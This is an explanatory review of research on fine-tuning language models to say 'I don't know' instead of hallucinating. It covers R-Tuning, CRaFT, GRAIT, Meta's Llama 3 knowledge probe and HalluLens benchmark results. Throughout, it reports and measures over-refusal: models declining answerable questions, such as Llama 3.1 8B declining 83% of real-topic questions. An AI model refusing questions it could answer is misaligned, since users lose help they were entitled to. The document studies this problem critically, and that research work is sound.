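In one experiment, Llama 2 7B was fine-tuned on multiple-choice questions. The target answer was B for half of the unfamiliar questions and C for the other half, while the answers to familiar questions were spread equally across all four letters. The fine-tuned model favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, its answers moved towards an even split between B and C.

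In a second experiment, researchers trained a model on three versions of a trivia dataset. When all the training targets were true answers, the model gave more wrong answers as the questions became less familiar. When the targets for unfamiliar training questions were "I don't know", the model gave that response more often as the questions became less familiar. The third version had just as many "I don't know" targets, but the researchers assigned them without regard to familiarity, and the model's tendency to abstain did not depend on whether the question was familiar. The effect of refusals in a dataset therefore depends on which questions they follow, so developers cannot predict it from the number of refusals alone.

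Reward models can also encourage hallucination when they are trained on facts the language model does not know. This matters for longer responses such as biographies, where answering "I don't know" would lose the parts the model does know. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning to discourage false details. They trained one reward model on biographies by GPT-3.5, which contained correct facts that Llama 2 had never learned. This taught the reward model to give high scores to unfamiliar claims, including false ones. They trained another on Llama 2's own attempts, where unfamiliar topics mostly came with errors and low scores. In the final biographies, 53% of the facts were true with the first reward model and 64% with the second, compared with 47% for supervised fine-tuning alone.

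If a model gives the same default response to all unfamiliar questions, a small set of examples that teach it to abstain could have a large effect. The set would only need enough unfamiliar questions to change the default, without covering every fact the model lacks. But the default depends on all the unfamiliar examples in the data. If 1% of a dataset teaches the model to decline unfamiliar questions and another 10% answers such questions confidently, ten of every eleven unfamiliar examples still teach it to guess.

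### How much a small set of examples can do

A September 2026 study of abstention, *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), provides evidence on smaller sets. The researchers began with 300 questions that a model should decline, mostly because nobody knows the answer or because the question contains a false premise. They then estimated how giving each fine-tuning example slightly more weight would change the probability of a suitable abstention on those questions. This estimate, known as an influence function, compares the changes that the example produces in the model's parameters with the changes that would make abstention more likely.

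Among the ranked examples, one that promoted abstention asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, which the response declined to give. Another, which suppressed abstention, asked whether two pieces of music were similar "or not something you know", and the response compared them confidently.

Luo and colleagues selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking and retrained four models after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their responses as abstentions. Deleting the examples or doubling their weight had weak, inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the responses raised abstention in all four models. The table shows the percentage of unanswerable questions that each model declined and, in brackets, the percentage of its abstentions that were on unanswerable questions (its precision).

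| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Promoting examples rewritten | Suppressing examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 (66.3) | 38.5 (66.3) | 43.0 (63.1) | 49.0 (61.7) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 (74.6) | 47.6 (67.2) | 56.1 (69.4) | 63.2 (63.8) |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 (72.5) | 47.5 (72.3) | 62.8 (66.0) | 49.3 (71.7) |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 (77.0) | 50.2 (72.7) | 59.7 (70.7) | 63.3 (67.7) |

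Changing 2.5% of the responses can thus noticeably shift a model's behaviour, and well-chosen examples have a larger effect than random ones. This fits Kang and colleagues' findings about placement. The weak effect of deletion suggests that removing confident answers is a poor substitute for showing the model what to say instead.

Luo and colleagues describe the resulting over-refusal as minor, but their figures suggest otherwise for some models. In the last column, OLMo2-7B's accuracy at deciding whether to answer was 70.0%, almost the same as the original 70.1%. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that its abstentions on answerable questions rose from about 11% to about 24%, cancelling out the gain on unanswerable questions.

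The study also can't show the effect of any single example, because the researchers ranked the examples individually but changed them in groups. Like Google's hedging prompts, most of their target questions did not require a model to detect a gap in its own knowledge.

Similar wording may also cause false refusals. In a test with reasoning questions, Dang and colleagues found that the harm from fine-tuning on unknown facts spread mainly to questions with similar wording. Accuracy fell by 16.6% on questions that used similar words but asked something different, and by only 6.7% on questions that asked the same thing in different words. If abstention spreads in the same way, training a model to decline every question beginning "When was" could suppress dates it has learned. Dang and colleagues did not train models to abstain, so this is a guess, but it is a good reason to include answerable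 questions with the same wording in the training data.

### False statements the model writes itself

Filtering the fine-tuning data can't remove every false or unfamiliar claim from training, because a model also trains on text it generates during reinforcement learning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the reward often depends only on the final answer. If the model states something false in its reasoning and still answers correctly, training reinforces the false statement too.

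Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured this effect in six open models. They collected false statements from reasoning that led to correct answers, turned each one into a multiple-choice question, and tested the models at several points in training. After a false statement earned a reward, the models chose it more often, by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from questions outside the training data.

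The model remembered a false claim about as well when it had corrected itself as when it had let the claim stand. On these results, retracting a statement that Mount Everest was in Arizona would do little to stop the model from remembering it. The effect was strongest for the hardest training questions, where few attempts succeed and the training algorithm gives each success more weight.

The result most relevant to abstention comes from a version of the test that included "None of the above", which was correct because all the other options were false. After training with the reward, the models chose it 7.23 points less often on average. A developer could therefore teach a model to abstain during SFT and later weaken that behaviour without adding any bad examples.

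The comparison with unrewarded statements is convincing evidence that the reward caused the rise in recall. The practical importance of this effect is less clear, because the rise is modest and picking a false statement from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. The researchers also found that the statements became more probable as free text, but did not measure how often the models repeated them in ordinary answers.

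### What happens inside the model

Training a model to abstain would be easier if it already had an internal signal of what it has learned. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a refusal response that is active by default. According to a summary in the Effective Altruism Forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, "known entity" features suppress this response. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can link to a meaning, in this case a familiar person or thing. On this account, a model hallucinates when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the fact in question.

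A model can recognise a name without knowing the facts about it. The forum post describes Gemma 2 2B confidently placing the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic. The entity features still worked as usual.

Ferrando et al. provide more direct evidence in *Do I Know This Entity?* by changing such signals in Gemma 2 2B. Strengthening one or another could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown ones when it would otherwise have refused. They found the signals in the pretrained model, but changing them also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that fine-tuning uses a mechanism already built during pretraining, which would help explain why a modest number of abstention examples can work. These results come from only one small model, tested in English.

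The same signals affect attention, the process by which a model draws on earlier words in the text. Ferrando et al. found that these signals disrupt the parts of the network that carry facts about an entity forward to the point where the answer begins. Dang and colleagues saw a related change in a model fine-tuned on unknown facts, which paid less attention to the name of the person in the question as its accuracy fell. When they restricted changes in attention during training, accuracy on the affected questions fell less. The attention shift is therefore probably part of the cause, though the restriction also slightly lowered the accuracy of a model trained only on known facts.

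*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, September 2026) examined the choice between answering and abstaining in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Just before a model starts its response, it assigns a score to every possible first token. The researchers subtracted the highest score for a token that would begin an abstention from the highest score for any other token. The sign of the difference matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

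To find the network components behind this difference, they added an adjustable gate to each component and trained the gates to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They repeated the training, first with pressure to open every gate and then with pressure to close every gate. The components whose gates did not change despite this pressure made up a median of 5.2% of the network's total. Those that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later, often too weakly to reverse the decision.

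Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised false abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A separate small classifier that read the activity of all the selected components cut false abstentions to 12.7% and made the right decision 81.4% of the time, 12.2 points more often than the models' own scores did. The models evidently contained information about answerability that they were not using, so training might improve their decisions about when to abstain instead of just making them abstain more often.

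Removing the answering components made the models switch from abstaining to answering far more often than the reverse, the opposite of what one would expect, which suggests that the division into answering and abstaining components is not clean. Nguyen and colleagues also studied only errors in which the model answered a question it should have declined, either because the question had no definite answer or because the supplied text was insufficient. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as an invented birthday, so the circuit may not explain those errors.

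## Refusal data built by testing what the model knows

Developers have to test what a model knows to write good abstention targets for it. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) turned this into a simple procedure in *R-Tuning* (Refusal-Aware Instruction Tuning), and Meta later used a related test to build refusal data for Llama 3.

### How R-Tuning works

1. Put each training question to the pretrained model once.
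2. Compare the model's answer with the reference answer. Questions it got right go into a certain set, and all others into an uncertain set.
3. Write a target response for each question. It gives the reference answer, followed by a fixed question about whether the model is sure, and then "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain set.
4. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

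The fine-tuned model answers each question and then completes the words "I am" with "sure" or "unsure". This is closer to hedging than to abstention, because the user still gets an answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version in which an expression of ignorance replaces the answer to every uncertain question. Gekhman and colleagues relabelled their Unknown examples in the same way.

To illustrate the steps, suppose two of the paper's test questions are in the training data, and the pretrained model correctly places the airline Lion Air in Jakarta but answers that the physicist Lee Alvin DuBridge worked in music.

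| | Where is Lion Air headquartered? | What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in? |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer | Jakarta | Music |
| Reference answer | Jakarta | Physics |
| Set | Certain | Uncertain |
| Target, standard version | Jakarta. I am sure. | Physics. I am unsure. |
| Target, replacement version | Jakarta. | The answer is unknown. |

In the test, a model trained with the replacement version answered "Jakarta" to one question and said it did not know the answer to the other. A model with ordinary fine-tuning answered "Music".

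Several of the 16 expressions used as replacement targets claim that nobody knows the answer, which is false for a question with a reference answer. One trained model made this error and hallucinated in its refusal, replying that it was impossible to know where Hippolyte Le Bas died, when he is known to have died in Paris.

The standard version has a different weakness, because its target for the DuBridge question teaches the model a fact it didn't know. Gekhman and colleagues found this kind of training harmful over many epochs. Zhang and colleagues trained for only one epoch, which probably limited the damage.

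Testing each question once also leads to wrong labels. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing still has a 25% chance of being right, and R-Tuning would then train it to say it was sure. An unsupervised variant, R-Tuning-U, asks each question ten times and measures how much the answers vary, using their entropy:

*u* = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where *p* is the share of attempts that gave a particular answer. Ten identical answers give an entropy of 0, a seven-to-three split gives 0.61, and ten different answers give 2.30. The half of the questions with the highest entropy get "I am unsure".

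The variant can sort questions without reference answers, although its training targets still include them. However, it counts a model as certain if the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, and it always counts exactly half the questions as uncertain, no matter how much the model knows.

### Fewer answers and better rankings

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA. They used ParaRel, a collection of short factual questions, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They split each dataset by domain, trained on questions from half of the domains, and tested on both halves.

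The table compares the replacement version of R-Tuning with ordinary fine-tuning on the true answers, both for the 13B model. The percentages of correct and wrong answers are calculated from the paper's figures for accuracy when answering and the share of questions answered. The last column gives the penalty per wrong answer above which R-Tuning scores higher.

| Test | Ordinary: correct / wrong | R-Tuning: correct / wrong | Accuracy when answering | Break-even penalty |
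|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained domains | 66.5 / 33.5 | 38.3 / 5.7 | 87.1% | 1.02 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 41.8 / 58.2 | 23.0 / 7.2 | 76.1% | 0.37 |
| MMLU, trained domains | 43.0 / 57.0 | 24.4 / 18.1 | 57.5% | 0.48 |
| MMLU, new domains | 51.2 / 48.8 | 32.5 / 15.8 | 67.3% | 0.57 |

R-Tuning removed most of the wrong answers but also 36% to 45% of the correct ones. On ParaRel questions from the trained domains, it removed slightly more correct answers than wrong ones, so it was worth using only if a wrong answer does more harm than a correct answer does good.

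Most of the R-Tuned model's gain in accuracy on the questions it answers comes from its choice of which questions to decline. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving the original pretrained model only the questions that the R-Tuned model had chosen to answer. On the trained ParaRel domains, the original model's accuracy rose from 41.5% on all questions to 78.5% on the selected ones, so the R-Tuned model was declining questions that were harder for the original. The R-Tuned model scored 87.1% on the selected questions, and fine-tuning accounts for the difference. On MMLU, fine-tuning added only two to five points.

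The standard version answers every question, so it can't raise its score by declining. Zhang and colleagues evaluated it with average precision, which measures how well a model ranks its own answers. They sorted the answers from most to least confident, calculated the share of correct answers up to and including each correct one, and averaged those shares. With four answers, two of them right, the score is 100% if the right ones come first and about 42% if they come last.

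| Average precision, R-Tuning / ordinary | 3B | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, trained domains | 93.2 / 92.9 | 93.6 / 93.3 | 94.4 / 94.0 |
| ParaRel, new domains | 69.4 / 68.4 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 77.3 / 64.1 |
| MMLU, trained domains | 25.0 / 24.2 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.9 / 51.9 |
| MMLU, new domains | 24.8 / 26.1 | 68.7 / 66.4 | 77.4 / 67.4 |

The smaller models gained little, and two of their scores fell by more than a point. The 13B model gained 10 to 17 points on three of the four tests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability to refuse emerges as models grow. But on two of those three tests, the ordinary 13B model scored well below the ordinary 7B model, so part of the gain comes from an unusually weak baseline.

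The results for R-Tuning-U are better evidence that training can improve confidence itself. The researchers compared it with an ordinarily fine-tuned model, using the agreement among that model's ten answers to each question as its confidence. R-Tuning-U was better calibrated in all 12 comparisons. For the 13B model on new MMLU domains, for example, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.078, against 0.200 for the ordinary model. R-Tuning-U also usually answered more questions correctly. Higher accuracy raises average precision, so its advantage on that score isn't all due to better ranking.

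R-Tuned models also declined 87% to 99% of questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats or how long an invented animal called a Leogoteo lives. Ordinary fine-tuned models declined between 1% and 35%. These tests contained no answerable questions, so they couldn't detect false refusals. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) uses UnknownBench, which can detect them because it includes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable prompts.

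### Why the method causes false refusals

A model that declines questions it would have guessed correctly inevitably loses some correct answers. But Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* that labelling data by correctness alone also causes needless refusals. They cite an experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which such training cut accuracy on the trivia dataset TriviaQA from 45.1% to 28.6%.

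One of the two causes they identify, which they call static conflict, is that very similar questions can get opposite labels. Suppose a model gives the right birthplace of one minor composer a 51% probability and a wrong one 49%, and for another composer the figures are reversed. The model is about equally unsure of both, but R-Tuning would label one question certain and the other uncertain. Training then teaches the model to answer one and refuse the other, though its internal state is almost the same for both, and it can start refusing questions it could have answered.

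To look for such conflicts, Zhu and colleagues compared the model's last-layer activity for different questions. Many of the "I don't know" examples had a close neighbour among the questions the model had answered correctly. They also showed mathematically that a tiny change in this activity can flip an answer from right to wrong while barely changing the model's certainty, measured by entropy, so certainty is a steadier basis for labels than correctness.

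The other cause is dynamic conflict, which arises because the model's knowledge changes during fine-tuning while the labels stay fixed. A question the model got wrong before training may become answerable halfway through, but its target is still "I don't know". The example then trains the model to refuse a question it can answer.

To estimate how common dynamic conflict is, the researchers briefly fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on questions it already answered correctly and confidently, a step they call rehearsal training. On MMLU, the probability of the right answer then rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below one half. But this figure includes even a rise from 20% to 21%, and some of the rises may reflect practice with multiple-choice questions. On TriviaQA, where the model has to produce the answer itself, only 12% to 23% of questions improved, depending on the amount of rehearsal.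 Dynamic conflict is therefore probably a smaller problem for open questions.

### CRaFT

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, CRaFT, discards the examples most likely to cause either conflict:

1. Measure the model's correctness and certainty on every training question. For open questions, correctness is the share of ten answers that are right, and certainty is how similar the ten answers are to each other.
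2. Carry out rehearsal training and measure correctness again.
3. Keep questions above a correctness threshold as candidates for answering. Keep questions below it as candidates for refusal only if rehearsal lowered their correctness.
4. From these candidates, select the known questions with the highest certainty and the unknown ones with the lowest.
5. Fine-tune the original model on the selection, with "I don't know" as the target for the unknown questions.

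The selection in step 4 leaves out questions that the model gets wrong with high certainty, even though these are the mistakes users are least likely to catch.

To compare methods, the researchers devised a Truthful Helpfulness Score (THS). They define it geometrically, but it reduces to

THS = correct − wrong × (*C*₀ ÷ *W*₀),

where *C*₀ and *W*₀ are the original model's percentages of correct and wrong answers. The original model always scores 0, and so does one that declines at random. The penalty for a wrong answer depends on the test. It is about 2 points on MMLU for Llama 3 8B, which originally got two thirds of the questions right, and 0.7 on Natural Questions.

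The table shows results for Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained one version on MMLU and tested it on other MMLU questions and on ARC-c, a set of science questions. They trained another on TriviaQA and tested it on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

| Test | Original: correct / wrong | Relabelling by correctness | CRaFT | THS, relabelling / CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8 / 33.1 | 63.9 / 21.6 | 53.3 / 9.6 | 20.4 / 34.0 |
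| ARC-c (not trained on) | 80.6 / 19.5 | 79.4 / 16.2 | 74.1 / 12.7 | 12.2 / 21.4 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8 / 33.2 | 45.4 / 13.2 | 43.5 / 10.9 | 18.8 / 21.5 |
| Natural Questions (not trained on) | 40.3 / 59.7 | 17.2 / 25.6 | 19.0 / 27.5 | −0.1 / 0.4 |

CRaFT has a better THS than plain relabelling on every test. It was meant to reduce false refusals, but it gave fewer correct answers than plain relabelling on three of these four tests, and on all four with Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, it gave 10.6 fewer correct answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. If a correct answer earns one point, that is an improvement when a wrong answer loses more than about 0.9 points, but the improvement comes from refusing more.

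This also casts some doubt on the explanation. If contradictory labels mainly caused false refusals, removing them should have brought correct answers back. On MMLU, the contradictory labels seem instead to have kept the model from learning to refuse. Four fifths of the examples in these experiments taught refusal, so removing the contradictions mostly made the training to refuse more consistent.

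### Choosing and weighting the examples

*GRAIT* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, chooses examples more directly. It calculates each example's gradient, the direction in which training on it would change the model's parameters. Among the unknown questions, it selects those whose gradients best match the group's average, since these should teach refusal most efficiently. It then gives more weight to examples that promote refusal of unknown questions more than refusal of known ones.

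Llama 3 8B answered 6.9% of MMLU questions wrongly with GRAIT, compared with 9.6% with CRaFT. It also answered fewer correctly, 50.4% compared with 53.3%. The weighting, which was meant to prevent false refusals, recovered only about one correct answer per 100 questions.

The choice of known questions had a much larger effect. Training on the known questions the model answered most reliably led to 50.4% correct and 6.9% wrong answers. Randomly chosen known questions led to 61.4% and 20.5%, and those it answered least reliably led to 64.0% and 25.3%. Known questions that the model only just gets right resemble unknown ones, so including them makes it answer more often, both correctly and incorrectly.

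The more a training example taught the model to refuse unknown questions, the more it also taught the model to refuse known ones, with a correlation of 0.886, so there may be a limit to what selecting examples can achieve. Zhu and colleagues conclude that such training can reduce false refusals but not eliminate them.

The training method can matter as much as the data, so a developer can't assume that a data selection method will work equally well with a different way of training. GRAIT used LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. When GRAIT retested CRaFT on TriviaQA with LoRA, Llama 3 8B's THS was 2.0, compared with 21.5 when all the parameters had been trained. GRAIT's own method scored 18.5 in the same LoRA test.

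In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) select examples using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether the model will answer a question correctly. The probe draws a boundary between known and unknown questions, and a question's distance from the boundary indicates how clear the case is. The probe did little better than chance on the tenth of the questions closest to the boundary, so the method, GeoDe, fine-tunes only on the quarter of the examples farthest from it.

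The reliability score, out of 100, combines how well the model answers questions it originally got right and how well it declines the others. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B scored 77.6 with the farthest quarter of the examples, 74.6 with a quarter from the middle and 73.2 with the nearest quarter. R-Tuning scored 75.0. A simpler filter, which kept only questions that the model got right or wrong in all ten attempts, reached 76.2, so using the probe added only 1.4 points. Keeping only the farthest 6.25% of the examples lowered the score to 68.1, which was worse than not filtering at all.

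An and colleagues also varied the share of answered examples in a fixed set of 20,000. When the share was higher, the model gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, especially on the easier tests. Much of the apparent difference between selection methods could therefore come from how often each one makes the model refuse, so it would be fairer to compare them at the same refusal rate.

Developers usually want models to refuse unsafe requests as well, and the order of training matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) taught Llama, Qwen and Gemma models both kinds of refusal. Teaching safety refusals first and abstention second substantially reduced the models' general ability and how often they answered correctly. Teaching abstention first preserved both, and the models still learned both kinds of refusal.

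### Does abstention carry over to other domains?

Zhang and colleagues call refusal a "meta-skill" that a model can learn on some tasks and use on others. They trained models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, HaluEval-QA, where R-Tuning raised the 13B model's average precision from 75.7 to 80.4. But HaluEval-QA supplies a passage with each question, as does one of the training datasets, so the new task was fairly similar to the training tasks.

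Later results on how well refusal training transfers to other datasets are mixed. Training on MMLU transferred fairly well to ARC-c, where GRAIT cut Llama 3 8B's wrong answers from 19.5% to 8.7% and its correct answers from 80.6% to 70.2%. Training on TriviaQA transferred badly to Natural Questions, although both consist of short factual questions. After CRaFT, the model declined more than half of the Natural Questions and got only 40.9% of the rest right. The original model got 40.3% right when answering all of them, so refusing at random would have worked about as well.

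Refusing the wrong questions may not be the only reason. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, with no refusals in the data, also damaged the model's performance on Natural Questions, where it correctly answered only about 30% of the questions it attempted. CRaFT's refusals may have been fairly well chosen for a model that had become worse at the task.

Telling the original Llama 3 8B to say "I don't know" when it didn't know worked better there than CRaFT, with a THS of 5.0 against 0.4. On TriviaQA itself, CRaFT did much better, scoring 21.5 against 12.0. An and colleagues also found that, on Natural Questions, R-Tuning only equalled a prompt of this kind with Llama 3 and did slightly worse than it with Qwen3, though GeoDe beat the prompt with both models. Developers who train a model to abstain should therefore compare it with a prompted model on subjects outside the training data.

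Abstention seems to carry over best to tasks with the same form as the training task. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on time-related questions, each paired with a document. Some questions had no answer, such as who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. The table shows how the 7B model's behaviour changed on three other tests, two of which supply no document.

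| Test | Unanswerable questions declined, before → after | Answerable questions declined, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 193 → 1,062 of 1,531 | 19 → 330 |
| MMLU | 17 → 42 of about 240 | 60 → 92 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 7 → 33 of 240 | 44 → 134 |

On SQuAD, the model declined 69% of the unanswerable questions, up from 13%. On the other two tests it still declined less than a fifth of them, and on HellaSwag it gained 26 correct refusals but also 90 false ones.

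The reverse step, from questions without a source to questions with one, is also costly. An and colleagues gave their TriviaQA-trained Llama 3 model passages that contained the answer. Wrong answers fell from 28.8% to 9.2%, but correct answers fell from 71.2% to 55.8% or less. (*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies R-Tuning directly to models that receive retrieved documents.)

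The effect of refusal training depends on the reason for declining as well as the task. When Luo and colleagues rewrote 2.5% of the fine-tuning responses, abstention rose most on the two types of question they had targeted, those with no known answer and those with a false premise. It rose much less on subjective questions and on questions that left out necessary context. A dataset that covers only one reason for declining may do little to increase abstention for other reasons.

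*You Only Pass Once* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is the threshold at which a model refuses. The researchers trained a probe on a 7B model, leaving the model unchanged, to either choose an answer or abstain. A probe trained on one dataset, MuSiQue, reached 68.2% accuracy on HellaSwag, below the 70.2% the model achieved with a prompt offering the same choice. But the abstention score of a probe trained on another dataset still separated answerable from unanswerable HellaSwag questions very well. The losses came from that probe's choice of answers and from the rule that turned its score into a decision. If fine-tuned models behave the same way, a developer could recover some of the lost performance by adjusting the threshold on a small sample from the new domain, without building new refusal data.

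## Llama 3 and the cost of false refusals

Meta built refusal data for Llama 3 with a method much like R-Tuning. On a benchmark published the following year, the largest Llama 3 model got a smaller share of its answers wrong than any of the 12 other models, but it declined to answer more than half of the questions.

### Meta's knowledge probe

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the models it released as Llama 3.1, cites Gekhman and colleagues for the principle that post-training should align a model to "know what it knows" rather than add knowledge. The developers applied this principle with what they call a knowledge probe. Unlike the probe in GeoDe, which examines the model's internal activity, this one tests its answers.

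1. Take a passage from the pretraining data.
2. Prompt Llama 3 to write a factual question about the passage.
3. Sample several answers to the question from Llama 3.
4. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is correct, with the passage as the reference.
5. Have Llama 3 judge whether each answer is informative.
6. If the answers are consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal.

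Suppose a passage mentions that the (invented) lighthouse at Tarrow Head was first lit in 1871, and the question asks for the year.

| Four sampled answers | Correct | Informative | Refusal written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1871, 1871, 1871, 1871 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1854, 1902, 1868, 1880 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 1868, 1868, 1868, 1868 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four variants of "a long time ago" | Not clearly | No | No |
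| 1871, 1854, 1871, 1902 | Half | Yes | Depends on what counts as consistent |

The informativeness check presumably keeps the developers from writing refusals where the model is already vague or already declines. The third row matters more because Meta's procedure targets confident mistakes directly. It creates refusals for questions that the model gets wrong with high certainty, whereas CRaFT discards them.

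Sampling several answers also makes lucky guesses less of a problem than in basic R-Tuning. Because the questions come from the pretraining data, a wrong answer usually means the model saw the fact and did not retain it. But the passage may be wrong. Meta acknowledges this and also collected a small set of labelled examples on sensitive topics where false or contradictory statements are common.

Meta trained the models in six rounds. Each round consisted of SFT followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favour the one that people preferred. In each round, Meta sampled new synthetic data from the latest models. If it also repeated the probe each time, the refusals would have reflected changes in what the model knew, but it is unclear from the report whether it did.

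Meta's report also omits the number of sampled answers, the cutoff for "consistently", the number of examples and the ratio of answers to refusals. An and colleagues found that this ratio can change a model's behaviour considerably. Meta reports no results for this data. Its benchmarks for the finished models cover general knowledge, instruction-following, mathematics, code, languages, tools and long documents, and none measures abstention. The report defines "false refusal" only for safety refusals, such as declining to explain how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.

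### Llama 3.1 on HalluLens

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built largely at Meta, provided the missing measurements. It counts a statement as a hallucination if the statement is inconsistent with the prompt or the training data, even if it is true. A model trained on data up to September 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date, but it is not hallucinating under this definition.

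Since they could not search the training data of every model, they assumed that it included Wikipedia and built three new tasks:

- PreciseWikiQA has 5,000 short questions, which a language model writes from Wikipedia pages. The pages range from central topics to obscure ones.
- LongWiki has 250 requests that need at least a paragraph in reply. Another model splits each reply into separate claims and checks them against Wikipedia.
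- NonExistentRefusal asks about invented animals, plants, medicines, businesses, events and products. A model fails if it treats the thing as real.

New questions can be generated for each evaluation, so developers cannot train on the test. Llama 3.1 70B graded the short answers, with about 97% accuracy in judging whether a model had abstained and 96% in judging whether an answer was correct.

PreciseWikiQA reports false refusals and hallucinations separately, whereas a single score would combine them. The false refusal rate is the share of all questions that a model declines. The hallucination rate is the share of attempted answers that are wrong or that the grader could not verify. The table shows ten of the 13 models. The "Wrong" column is calculated from the published rates, and the last column comes from NonExistentRefusal.

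| Model | Declined | Correct | Wrong | Wrong, of questions answered | Invented things treated as real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1% | 8.7% | 8.2% | 48.4% | 13.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0% | 30.1% | 17.9% | 37.3% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8% | 31.6% | 11.6% | 26.8% | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0% | 39.8% | 40.1% | 50.2% | 40.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6% | 17.7% | 18.7% | 51.3% | 39.8% |
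| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7% | 19.0% | 24.4% | 56.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 52.6% | 43.3% | 45.2% | 42.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 19.2% | 25.6% | 55.2% | 68.3% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9% | 18.4% | 65.6% | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1% | 24.2% | 74.7% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate, 26.84%, but its false refusal rate was 56.77%. GPT-4o answered almost every question. Per 100 questions, it gave 21 more correct answers than the Llama model and 32 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point and a refusal earns zero, the Llama model scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.66 points.

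The 56.77% figure probably overstates false refusals, because Bang and colleagues count every abstention as false. They reason that the answer was in the training data, an assumption that *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) calls a "documented approximation". Even if the answer was in the training data, the model may not have retained it, in which case declining is correct.

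Comparing the two 70B models gives a rough estimate of how many abstentions were false refusals. Llama 3.3 answered 32 more questions per 100 than Llama 3.1. About 10 of the extra answers were correct and 22 were wrong, so only about three in ten were right. If the same proportion applied to the 405B model, about 17 of its 57 abstentions per 100 questions would be false refusals, which is still about a third of the questions it could have answered.

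A high refusal rate did not guarantee accurate answers. Claude 3 Sonnet declined as often as Llama 3.1 405B, but its answers were wrong more than twice as often. Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the questions about real topics and avoided treating invented things as real in 87% of cases, compared with 57% and 93% for the 405B model. The comparison is loose, since one task asks for a specific fact and the other for a description, but it suggests that much of the small model's caution did not depend on whether the thing was real.

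The 405B model's hallucination rate was also fairly steady across central and obscure topics, while GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet hallucinated more on obscure ones. A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low should show this pattern, because it answers fewer of the hard questions.

Llama 3 405B's advantage disappeared in longer answers. On LongWiki, whose prompts avoided the most obscure topics, it declined only 9% of requests, and Wikipedia supported 57% of its claims, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 65% for Claude 3 Haiku. A model that has learned to decline whole questions may still include doubtful details when it writes a paragraph.

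### Did the probe data cause this?

Meta's probe data should produce a model that abstains often and gives relatively few wrong answers. If Meta tested each size separately, the data would also explain why the 8B model declined most often, since a smaller model fails more questions and would get more refusals in its training data.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) offers some indirect support. Kazei trained simple classifiers to predict whether a model's answer would be correct from its internal activity just before it responds. Other classifiers saw only features of the question, such as its wording. On two trivia datasets, the classifier that used Llama 3.2 3B's activity beat the best question-only classifier by 21 to 25 percentage points, two to six times the margin for Qwen3-1.7B. About 81% of Llama's margin remained when Kazei applied the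 classifier to a different dataset, while the margins for Qwen and Gemma 2 2B collapsed.

Kazei points out that the Llama 3 report describes a stage that uses knowledge probing to generate refusals, while the Qwen3 and Gemma reports describe nothing similar. The Gemma reports mention refusal data but not how the team made it. But the three models also differ in their pretraining, and the 2024 Llama 3 report does not cover Llama 3.2 3B, which came later.

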